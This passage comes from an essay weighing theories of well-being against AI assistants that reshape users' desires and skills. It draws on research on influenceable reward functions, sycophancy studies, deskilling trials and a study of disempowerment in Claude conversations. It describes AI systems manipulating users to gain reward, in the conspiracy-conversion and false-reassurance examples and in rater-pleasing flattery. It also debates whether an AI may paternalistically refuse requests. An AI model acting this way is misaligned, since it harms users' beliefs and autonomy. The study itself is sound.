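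|---|---|---|
| If she does not train | 0 | −2 |
| If she trains | 8 | 6 |

She prefers the life without training whether or not she trains. Training makes her fonder of everything, and she remembers the easy years with particular affection. But she would have been indifferent to the easy life while living it (0), and she likes the trained life while living it (6). Bykvist would compare only these two attitudes, which lie on the table's diagonal, and conclude that the training is better for her. On his view, how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant. He defended the same idea in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, and McKerlie (2007) sums up its advice as creating whichever future self will have the higher well-being.

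This advice is sensible for someone choosing between Oxford and Sweden but risky for an assistant that can change people at will. The forum essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a pill that would replace the philosopher Richard Arneson's desires and leave him better satisfied over his lifetime. He would not be deceived about what he was doing or whether his relationships were real. If only lifetime satisfaction matters, he should take it. *Well-Being, The Self, and Radical Change* (2019) raises a general difficulty for the view that the best choice is the one whose future contains the most welfare, judged by the facts at that future time. The view has trouble explaining why many radical changes seem bad for the person. The size of the change can't be the whole explanation, since growing up changes people more than most imaginary pills would.

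Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, also counts the present self's preferences. His character Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the novel would have met them, and wish she had written it. Many kinds of training raise people's standards in this way. A nurse who learns to recognise excellent care will find more faults in her own, which is one reason life B has so much frustration.

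Pettigrew proposes that a person in this position treat herself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values, and decide by a weighted average of those values. In a simplified version, suppose the untrained nurse rates life without the training at 10 and life with it at 4, but would rate them at 2 and 9 once trained. If her present and future selves have equal weight, life without the training averages 6 and life with it averages 6.5, so she should train. If her present self has 60 per cent of the weight, the averages are 6.8 and 6, so she should not.

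The method shows exactly what the two selves disagree about, but someone still has to set the weights and find a way to compare how much each self cares. The method has another problem when an assistant decides which future selves there will be. If it can produce a nurse who adores the game, her values will count in the average too, unless we give her less weight because of how she came to have them. To do that, we would need to know which ways of changing people are acceptable.

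L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) did much to start this debate. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what the person values. She objects to methods like Pettigrew's because people often don't know beforehand how much they would value the outcome. The nurse's assistant might be able to tell her this from other nurses' records, but Paul doubts that people choose authentically when they rely on such evidence instead of their own grasp of the outcome.

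The trained nurse's gratitude is weak evidence that the training was good for her, just as the contented gamer's gratitude is weak evidence in favour of the game. Pettigrew reports a similar worry that Paul raised with Cass Sunstein about nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. One test of a nudge is whether the person approves of it afterwards, but if the nudge leads to a transformative experience, she may approve only because it changed her values.

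### Rewarding a machine when the person changes

Engineers who build a machine to satisfy someone's preferences have to choose among these rules, whether or not they notice. Micah Carroll and his colleagues set out the choice in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the usual mathematical model, a Markov decision process, the world is in some state, the machine acts, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll's group adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The machine's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function R. The total score over H steps is

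R(step 1) + R(step 2) + … + R(step H)

and the designer has to decide which θ supplies the R for each step. The researchers compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose desires score each step | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as she is at that step | Rewards turning her into someone easier to please |
| Final | The person as she is at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to the way the machine changed her |
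| Initial | The person as she was at the start | Locks in her first desires, and may leave her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the machine | Gives up on improving her desires beyond that, and can still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time | The person at that step, but the machine may not alter how her desires develop | Rules out teaching that changes what she wants, and often any action at all |
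| Myopic | The person at that step, with no planning ahead | Cannot plan a course of training, but can still choose clickbait |
| Privileged | One set of desires that the designer considers correct | The designer has to say which, and pursuing them can drive her away from them |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that could come about, each with a veto | Often permits only inaction |

Recommender systems that learn from clicks and plan over many steps come closest to the real-time objective. The researchers illustrate this objective with Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would become an enthusiast if a system showed him some. The first exposure scores −100, because Bob still hates it, and each later one scores +100, so converting him is the best plan over three or more steps. The researchers also prove a result for simple cases in which the machine can make one permanent change to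 a person. If the change would raise her average score above anything the machine could achieve without it, a machine that plans far enough ahead will make the change, however much she objects at first. Both the training and the game would raise the nurse's score, but the game would raise it more.

Shortening a system's time horizon prevents some kinds of influence and encourages others. A system that optimizes only for the next click gains nothing by spending weeks changing what Bob wants, but it does gain by serving clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and erodes the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

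Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles the final objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then score well by winning the rater over, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattery can be understood this way.

Going by the desires a person starts with can keep those desires from changing, though it seems the safer choice. A therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie approves of while he still approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought may encourage them, even if he was about to start questioning them. An assistant that learned the nurse's desires before any training would likewise keep her in life A. Serving a person's initial desires can also turn them against those desires. Derek, in an example adapted from Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant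 that serves this ambition will get him to become one. He will then hate it, but the assistant will keep him writing anyway.

The most cautious objective, ParetoUD, permits a plan only if no version of the person would rate it below what would happen if the assistant did nothing. If the assistant does nothing, the nurse stays in life A, which her untrained self prefers to life B, so ParetoUD rules out the training. It would also rule out the drug, but it would rule out almost all demanding education too, unless the student wanted it from the start.

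All eight objectives have this problem because their formulas contain only how much each version of a person likes each thing. The numbers in Bob's case would also fit a boy who hates his first violin lesson and then comes to love playing. Carroll and colleagues note that retelling an example can make the influence look welcome without changing the mathematics. Their examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which desires should count.

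*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) builds on this analysis. It assumes that a system people use heavily will change what they want, and proposes limits on how the system may do so. The system would maximise an estimate of a person's true well-being, which includes flourishing and satisfied preferences, subject to five constraints. It should avoid setting her short-term wants against her longer-term commitments and values. At the end of her life, she should still endorse the course it has taken. Her desires may move only so far, and so fast, from where they would have gone under some baseline. Her factual errors should not grow. The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should preserve her ability to shape her own future.

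The constraint on factual errors would prevent some clear abuses. Carroll's group describes Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, and she ends up eating badly and feeling fine. The constraint would forbid soothing her with false reassurance, but the requirement that she endorse the result would not, because by the end she does endorse it.

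A limit on how far desires may move applies to good teachers as much as to casinos. Kanwal and Tran try to address this by letting the baseline vary, and suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. Tutors change students a great deal, so an assistant could too. But choosing a good tutor as the baseline for a cardiology assistant, and not a good croupier as the baseline for a gambling app, already requires a judgement about which changes are for the better. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that alignment remains underdetermined without such judgements. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch with no experiments, and it leaves open how to measure most of its quantities.

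### Does an objective standard escape the problem?

Perfectionists do have a view about which changes are for the better. The training develops the nurse's reasoning and social abilities, the drug develops nothing, and the game develops very little if the assistant always lets her win. So a perfectionist ranks B first, both before and after the training. He can also rank it above training that gave her equally strong desires for expensive watches and fulfilled as many of them, even though the sum is the same for both.

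The perfectionist's standard doesn't change when the nurse's desires do, but he has to defend it against people who hold other standards. He has chosen what Carroll's group calls a privileged objective, and he can't use their model to check whether he chose well. Pettigrew finds this sort of objectivism implausibly strong. The nurse's opinions about what is worthwhile may also change along with her desires, so her agreement with the perfectionist after two years of training is no better evidence for his standard than her gratitude is.

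An objective standard also leaves some choices open, since the philosopher's life and the fiddler's may be equally worthwhile. Bykvist points out that an objectivist who lets preferences break the tie faces the original problem of deciding which preferences count. The problem is much less serious when both lives are good, because little can go wrong if the person's present preference decides.

Hybrid theorists, who require both worth and enjoyment, face the question of timing more often. If the two are multiplied, cardiology does nothing for the nurse now but would do a lot for her once the training had taught her to enjoy it. A hybrid theorist can borrow Bykvist's answer and count the enjoyment she has while living each life, which favours the training. A drug with no worth does nothing for her however much she loves it, so the assistant gains nothing by making her love it. This combination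 seems to handle the nurse's case better than either theory does alone. It depends on judgements of worth, but fairly crude judgements are enough to rule out drugs and rigged games. Deciding whether cardiology has a worth of 10 or 7 is much harder, and an assistant that treated such figures as exact could talk people out of good lives.

In many cases the assistant won't need an objective standard, because the person already wants to change. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything and thinks joking wastes time, yet he wishes he valued frivolity a little more. If he spends time with his friend Gail, he expects his preferences to drift towards hers. Because he already has a desire about his future desires, a desire theorist can approve of helping him without choosing between his present and future selves. Carroll and colleagues admit that their model can't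 express such wishes directly, so the conflict may be less common than the model suggests. Many people who enrol in a nursing course, for example, hope it will change what they care about as well as what they can do.

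## Do people want AI to strengthen them, and does it?

If most people already want to become more capable, the dispute between desire theorists and perfectionists may matter less in practice than in theory. An assistant that satisfied these people's preferences would have to make them more capable. A desire theorist can therefore answer the complaint about thin lives by saying that the nurse is a philosopher's invention and that hardly any real user would choose a life like hers. Whether this is right depends on what people want from AI and on how using it affects their abilities.

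### What people hope for

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, asking set questions and adapting its follow-ups to the answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) reports that 80,508 people took part, from 159 countries and in 70 languages.

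The interviewer asked what AI would do for people if they could wave a magic wand. Claude afterwards sorted each person's answer into a single category. (About 1 per cent described no hope.)

| Main hope | Share | What people in the category wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | To hand over routine work and concentrate on harder problems |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | To grow, heal or change, with AI as a guide or companion |
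| Life management | 13.5% | Help with schedules, planning and remembering things |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | More time for family, rest and hobbies |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Income and security |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Progress against disease, poverty and other large problems |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | To start a business or make one grow |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | Knowledge and skills |
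| Creative expression | 5.6% | To make art, games, music, films or books |

Personal transformation and learning, which together make up 22 per cent, come closest to a wish to be strengthened. The true share could be higher, because each person was counted under only one heading, and someone who wants to hand over her paperwork to concentrate on difficult cases also wants to use her abilities. It could also be lower, because among those who hoped for personal transformation, 5 per cent wanted a romantic relationship with an AI, and 21 per cent wanted mental health support, which may or may not leave a person more capable.

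Many people began by talking about productivity but named a different goal when the interviewer asked why they wanted to be more productive. Someone who wanted AI to deal with emails, for example, might really want more time with family. This resembles Harsanyi's patient, who asks for a particular drug but whose deeper preference is to get well. A freelancer in Japan hoped to spend less brain power on clients' problems and more time reading books. A perfectionist would have little reason to object to that, as long as the freelancer used the time to read.

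An assistant that served these hopes would therefore strengthen many people. But people do not always ask for what they hope for. One respondent in South Korea earned excellent grades by memorising answers from AI, and described reproaching themselves strongly for it. A desire theorist can explain what went wrong, since this person evidently wanted to learn as well as to get the grades. However, an assistant that went only by the requests would probably have concluded that the person just wanted answers.

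When discussing what could go wrong, 16 per cent of people worried that AI would make them or others lose skills or stop thinking critically, and 22 per cent worried about losing autonomy. But 12 per cent worried that AI is too restricted, and some of them objected to paternalistic filtering. If an assistant refused to write essays so that its users would learn, it would please some people who fear losing their skills and annoy some who already find AI too restrictive. The same person often had both a hope and a related fear. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were about three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

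The interviewer also asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards what each person hoped for, and 81 per cent said that it had. This is a low bar, since even a small step would count. The largest group, 32 per cent, described faster work. Another 17 per cent had found AI a useful partner to think with, 10 per cent had learned something, 9 per cent had built something previously out of their reach, 7 per cent had got help with research, and 6 per cent had found emotional support. The other 19 per cent said that it had not. Anthropic sorted these answers by the kind of help people had received, so the 10 per cent who had learned something may not be the people who most wanted to learn.

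Over the whole interview, 33 per cent of people mentioned learning as a benefit of AI, and 91 per cent of those had already experienced it. The loss of thinking skills was mentioned by 17 per cent, fewer than half of whom had seen it first-hand. Teachers had seen it most often, at 24 per cent. Among tradespeople, 45 per cent had experienced benefits for learning and 4 per cent had seen skills decline. Anthropic suggests that AI may help most when people choose to learn, and less in institutions where students can use it as a shortcut. Another possible explanation is that teachers set tests, so they regularly find out what their students can do without AI. A plumber who learns from a chatbot may go years without checking how much he would know on his own.

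The respondents had found Claude useful enough to keep using it, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears. Anthropic, which sells Claude, used Claude to conduct the interviews and sort the answers. The ranking still shows what a very large number of enthusiasts want, but people who have given up on AI or never tried it might rank their hopes differently.

### The experience machine in reverse

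Experiments with Nozick's experience machine may show what people would want from a far more powerful AI, which interviews about present-day chatbots do not show. If most people refuse to plug in because they care about reality, an AI that serves their preferences has no reason to lead them into pleasant illusions.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality. But the students may have had other reasons for refusing the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who chose reality had ignored some part of the story, as people do when they worry that the machine will break down. The students may also have preferred the life they already had because of status-quo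 bias, an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, restates his long-standing argument that this bias helps explain why people refuse the machine.

De Brigard tested this by reversing the scenario, asking students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave it. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) describes three versions, each with about 24 students. In one, the student would wake up in a maximum-security prison; in another, as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco; and the third didn't describe real life at all. Students found life in Monaco about as attractive as the life they knew nothing about, which is odd if they cared only about pleasure and reality. De Brigard's explanation was that people also want their lives to stay as they are.

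Only 3 of 24 students said they would leave the machine for prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this 13 per cent as the share of people who choose reality when they start inside the machine. That makes the effect of starting inside look much larger than it was, because people can prefer a pleasant illusion to prison without any bias towards staying in the machine. The groups were also so small that the margin of error can reach 20 percentage points either way.

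Weijers tried to remove the bias in stages. He first took out details of Nozick's story that might distract people, and the share who preferred reality fell by 16 percentage points. It fell by another 12 when students decided what was best for a stranger instead of themselves, and by another 12 when the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine. In this last version, 55 per cent of the 77 students thought that the stranger should choose the machine. That is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, and Weijers concluded that the scenario gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

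The philosopher Basil Smith objects that it can be reasonable to want one's life to stay the same. Someone who leaves the machine loses the friends and home she knew there, and she may value them for good reasons. Weijers later found some support for this. In a survey of 140 American adults, 42 per cent thought it would be best for themselves to accept a permanent place in a machine. In a second version of the story, all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68 per cent of 101 respondents would accept. In both versions, the machine supplied only imitations of these people. For many respondents, then, the main attraction of reality was the company of particular people.

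These results weaken the claim that we can rely on people's preferences to keep them from thin lives. If people are attached mainly to the life they have, a student who does her own work will resist handing it over to an assistant. But if she has come to rely on the assistant by forty, she will resist taking the work back. An assistant that served her preferences at each age would preserve whatever she was used to. If Smith is right about friends, she may also find it harder to care about unaided work once her colleagues all wear earpieces. A desire theorist could try to correct for status-quo bias, as he corrects for false beliefs. But when Weijers tried to remove the bias, support for reality fell below half.

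In another variant, Hindriks and Douven replaced Nozick's machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful without changing how they perceive the world. The share who chose pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The nurse's life is more like the pill than the machine because her patients and friends are real, so people may find such a life easier to accept than Nozick's example suggests.

The experiments concern imaginary choices, and many participants were students. The results also don't show whether contact with reality is good for someone who does not want it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we cannot deduce what is valuable from what most people value. At most, the best explanation for why so many people value something might be that it is valuable, and status-quo bias now offers another explanation.

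### Practising with help

People who want to learn may still fail to if an AI does the work for them. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this in mathematics lessons at a large high school in Turkey. The randomised trial ran in the autumn of 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, over four ninety-minute sessions that covered about 15 per cent of the term's curriculum (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

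One group of students practised with their textbooks and notes. A second could also use GPT Base, a chat program built on the AI model GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with safeguards. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, teachers helped design it, and it gave students hints instead of answers. All three groups then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results.

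| Group | Practice problems solved correctly, compared with no AI | Test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

Suppose a student without AI would solve 10 practice problems and score 60 on the test. Then a student with GPT Base would solve about 15 problems and score about 50, while a student with GPT Tutor would solve about 23 and score about 60.

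Bastani and colleagues think that students used GPT Base as a crutch during practice and then did worse when they had to work alone. Its developers had told it to act as a mathematics tutor, but that evidently wasn't enough to prevent this. GPT Tutor largely prevented the harm, but it taught students no more than their textbooks did, even though they solved more than twice as many practice problems with it. Both programs would have seemed very helpful to anyone who looked only at performance in practice.

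The trial gives perfectionists no advantage over desire theorists, because students usually want to do well in tests. A desire theorist can say that GPT Base satisfied a small desire for the answer and frustrated a larger desire to do well in the test. The theories would disagree only about a student who knew they had learned less and did not mind.

Bastani's trial is strong evidence about these lessons, since the researchers compared groups directly and tested them without help. But it covered only four sessions in one school and used a model from 2023. A newer model might explain mathematics better, but it might also give students even less reason to try. The comparison group also had a teacher and a textbook, and a student with no teacher might gain from a program that adds nothing to an ordinary classroom. In Anthropic's interviews, the hope of learning was most common in Central and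 South Asia, where people spoke of teacher shortages and the cost of private tuition.

### Skills that people already have

A person can also lose an ability she has developed. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Some hospitals use software that marks suspicious areas on the live video from the camera.

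*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The doctors used AI software in some examinations but not others. The study compared only unassisted examinations, from the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

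The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But Budzyń and colleagues did not assign anyone at random. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or something else may have changed between the two periods. The review treats the result as an early signal. Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may only have got used to waiting for its prompts, and might have recovered after a few weeks without it.

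For beginners, the effect may go the other way. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with detection software later did better on quality measures when working independently than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study used past records from only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily account for the result. Still, a beginner could plausibly learn what an adenoma looks like from software that points it out, while an expert who already knows might stop looking so carefully. Following both beginners and experts forward in time is a better way to separate these effects, and Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did this with doctors at different levels of experience in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

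The Polish doctors' case is closer to the nurse's than the Turkish students' case is, because patients need not suffer from the doctors being worse at detection without the software if it is available at every examination. A perfectionist would usually still count the decline as a loss to the doctors themselves. A desire theorist would ask whether the doctors minded, which the detection rate does not measure.

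Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, explains why it is hard to generalize from such studies to whole populations. Companies have records of how enormous numbers of people use AI. These records cover tasks and outputs but not whether the users could have done the tasks alone, so they show much more about how people use expertise they already have than about whether anyone is gaining new expertise. Trials such as Bastani's in mathematics, or Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) in programming, can test ability more directly. But they cover narrower groups and settings, and Fan notes that their results vary a good deal with how people interact with the AI.

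Fan argues that we cannot tell from present measurements whether AI has eroded skills across the population. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to independent tests of what they can do, and varying whether the AI supplies answers, hints, feedback or evaluation. This could show which kinds of help leave people more capable after a year or two. But the nurse's decline takes twenty years, and nobody has used assistants like hers for nearly that long.

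### Approving of bad help

Research on flattery suggests that we cannot count on people to notice when an assistant is leaving them worse off. If they did notice, they would presumably rate it lower, and developers who trained on those ratings would correct the fault. AI researchers call a system sycophantic if it agrees with or praises its users too much.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave eleven AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Other members had voted that each poster was in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases. The researchers also gave the models thousands of statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone or behaving irresponsibly. The models endorsed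 the action in 47 per cent of the responses that took a side.

Cheng's group then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a quarrel, imagined themselves as the person in the wrong, and read either a flattering or an unflattering reply from an AI. In another, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had modified it either to endorse people's behaviour about as often as commercial models do or to be less flattering.

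After talking about their own conflicts with the flattering chatbot, people rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. Yet they rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. The flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may partly explain why people were less willing to make amends.

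The version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in all. It again finds that a single conversation made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

These experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. In the conversations about real conflicts, nobody heard the other side. Some participants may have been in the right, and a chatbot that relieved them of needless guilt may have done them good. The experiment with imagined quarrels avoids this problem because other people had already judged that the person was in the wrong. Its effect was about twice as large, a rise of two points in how right participants thought they were. But it is easier to change someone's mind about an imaginary quarrel, so the half-point and one-point effects are probably a better guide to ordinary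 use.

The nurse's AI assistant tells her who was right after she quarrels with a friend. If she rates its answers and its makers train it to earn high ratings, it may learn to tell her that she was right. If the nurse wants to keep her friends, or to know the truth about how she treated them, a desire theorist can object to this as strongly as a perfectionist can.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for similar patterns in everyday use by analysing 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models rate the conversations and summarise common patterns. The models rated whether a conversation could give the person false beliefs, whether the person handed over moral judgements to the AI, and whether the person handed over decisions or actions that depend on personal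 values. The researchers call these forms of disempowerment potential, rather than disempowerment, because a single conversation seldom shows what the person went on to believe or do.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000 daily. The risks were concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential, compared with below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

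One group of users had Claude write romantic messages for them over fifty or a hundred exchanges, and also choose the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. They accepted the text with little or no change and came back for the next message. The nurse also lets her assistant word her messages to friends. In about fifty conversations, users said they had sent messages Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me".

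Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowerment only when a person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on her values. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS can still do both. The researchers also think that people must discover their values for themselves, and that AI should not impose good ones. This makes their standard closer to an informed-desire theory than to perfectionism. By that standard, the nurse's weak grasp of cardiology would not by itself disempower her, though letting an assistant speak for her among her friends might.

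When users rated their conversations, they gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more disempowerment potential. In conversations that users submitted with feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why. The increase could reflect changes in which users gave feedback, in how much they trusted AI, or in the models themselves.

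All these figures depend on ratings by Claude. The researchers report that more than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level on everything except the severe cases. The study covers only one company's chatbot. Because it treats each conversation separately, it cannot show whether a person who relied on Claude in December was less able to manage alone by March.

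The thumbs-up ratings may reflect a conflict between what users want in the moment and in the longer run. If so, a desire theorist and a perfectionist can both object to what the assistant is doing. Sharma and colleagues also consider that people may have a robust desire to defer to someone else, in which case a desire theorist might have to accept that being told what to do is good for these users. Later regret would be a sign that users had wanted something else, and some of those who sent messages Claude had written did express regret. But most of the users who acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed went on believing them, and would probably give the same rating a year later.

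## What would each account have a powerful AI do?

Desire theorists and perfectionists would both approve of a developer who stopped a chatbot from flattering its users. They would start to disagree about an assistant that was honest, patient and better than its user at almost everything. Suppose that Irene, who is fifty, has such an assistant. Her job assessing insurance claims is gone for good, but she has a secure income. She asks the AI to run her affairs and fill her days with entertainment. In her twenties she wanted to play the cello, but she never found the time and has hardly thought about it since.

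The AI has to decide whether to run her affairs as she asks, and whether to suggest the cello. Suppose she takes it up, finds the first weeks discouraging, and asks for motorised gloves that guide her hands so she sounds good at once. The AI then has to decide whether to supply the gloves or let her struggle.

| What guides the AI | Run her affairs? | Suggest the cello? | Refuse her the gloves? |
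|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | Yes | No, unless she still wants to play | No |
| Informed preferences | Yes, unless she would object once she saw where it led | Yes, if she would want to play once she knew what it was like | Only if, fully informed, she would want it to refuse |
| Objective list | Yes, except where her friends are concerned | Yes, or something else that offers achievement and company | Perhaps, after weighing achievement against pleasure |
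| Perfectionism | Only the routine parts, until something else exercises her judgement | Yes, or another demanding pursuit | Yes |
| Hybrid theory | Yes | Yes, because she would probably come to enjoy it | Only if she would probably keep going without them |

### One woman, three decisions

All five accounts allow the AI to do most of the paperwork. No list theorist counts doing tax returns or arranging boiler repairs as a good. For a hybrid theorist, doing her tax return has almost no worth and Irene hardly enjoys it, so she loses very little by handing it over. A list theorist would make an exception for any affairs that are really part of a friendship, such as deciding what to write to her sister.

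Only perfectionists would object to handing the rest to the AI. Now that Irene has no job, running her household may be her main chance to pursue many aims that fit together, as Hurka's practical perfection requires. A perfectionist would let the AI fill in the forms but leave her some of the planning, such as how to spend the year's money, until she had another equally demanding project.

The case for suggesting the cello is least clear if the AI follows Irene's actual preferences, because most desire theorists don't count a desire that a person has lost. Brandt imagined a six-year-old who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. If at fifty he would rather stay at home, hardly anyone thinks he should go for the boy's sake. But Irene may still want to play. On Baber's account of preference, she still prefers playing if she would choose it when somebody offered,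 so even an AI that follows her actual preferences has reason to mention the cello once, to find out. If she says no, it will drop the subject. An AI guided by one of the other accounts might suggest something else, or ask again in the spring.

Her old wish matters differently on the other four accounts. For an informed-preference theorist, it is weak evidence of what she would want if she knew more, since she knew very little about playing when she formed the wish. A list theorist may think a choir would be just as good for her and would bring her company sooner. A perfectionist might notice that she spent decades weighing doubtful evidence and suggest local history instead. The wish matters most to a hybrid theorist, because it suggests that she could enjoy this particular worthwhile activity.

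The accounts disagree most sharply about the gloves. Suppose playing with the gloves has a worth of 2 and Irene's enjoyment of it is 7, while playing unaided has a worth of 8 and her enjoyment of it would be 5 once she is past the beginner's stage. If a hybrid theorist multiplies worth by enjoyment, playing with the gloves scores 14 and playing unaided scores 40. But if the AI refuses the gloves, she may give up, and then the cello scores 0. Refusing has the higher expected score only if her chance of persevering is more than 35 per cent (14 divided by 40). A perfectionist doesn't need to work out these odds, because playing with the gloves exercises hardly any of Irene's abilities, so she loses almost nothing by going without them, even if she then gives up.

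Gloves that did a little less each week might be acceptable under every account. Irene would hear something like music from the start, and by the end of the year she would be making it herself. GPT Tutor's hints were a crude version of the same idea. The accounts would still differ on what the AI should do if she asked it to keep the gloves' help at the same level.

### A good life and a good rule

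None of this settles what rule the AI should follow. A theory of well-being is about what makes Irene's life good for her, but the AI needs a rule it can follow when it is unsure what that is and is also serving millions of other people. A tennis player's aim is to win, but she will probably play better by watching the ball than by thinking about the score. Similarly, a perfectionist could believe that Irene would be better off without the gloves and still want the AI to hand them over when she asks.

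He has several reasons to want this. Deciding how to live exercises practical reason, so an AI that overrules Irene takes away some of what a perfectionist values. It may also be wrong about her. If it refuses too often, she can switch to a competing product that never suggests anything difficult. An AI also repeats its mistakes with a huge number of people. An aunt who believes that everyone should learn an instrument bothers only a few nephews, but an AI with the same belief could push people across a whole country into lessons they don't want.

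Someone who accepts another of the five accounts can also recommend deferring to Irene. A list theorist who counts autonomy as a good has a direct reason, and a hybrid theorist knows that people seldom enjoy what others have forced on them. Desire theorists have the most obvious reason, but their theory doesn't always imply that the AI should obey. If Irene asks on Monday to be kept at her practice whatever she says, and on Thursday asks for the afternoon off, the AI has to frustrate one of these desires.

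If everybody recommends deference, the choice of theory might seem not to matter. It still affects everything the AI does without being asked, including what it mentions, what it does by default, and how hard it tries to make the cello sound attractive. It also affects what its developers count as success when they compare two versions. If one version leaves a million people like Irene content with films and the other leaves slightly fewer of them content but many of them playing, the developers need a view about well-being to know which to release. (Whether an AI may ever refuse someone for her own good is a further question, about consent as well as welfare.)

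### A machine that realises preferences

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed a rule based on preferences in *Human Compatible* (2019). His machine's only objective is to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell means preferences about whole lives. We can imagine showing Irene two very detailed films, each of a life she might lead, and asking which life she would rather live. Her request for entertainment is evidence about which she would choose, but it isn't conclusive.

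Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people overrule it. In Russell's example, a robot called Robbie is considering whether to book a hotel for Harriet. As far as Robbie knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely, so going ahead without asking has an expected value of 10. If Robbie proposes the hotel and waits, there is a 40 per cent chance that Harriet dislikes the plan and stops it, for a value of 0, and a 60 per cent chance that she likes it, in which case the average value is 30. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Robbie should wait. By the same reasoning, Irene's AI should propose the cello and not enrol her without asking.

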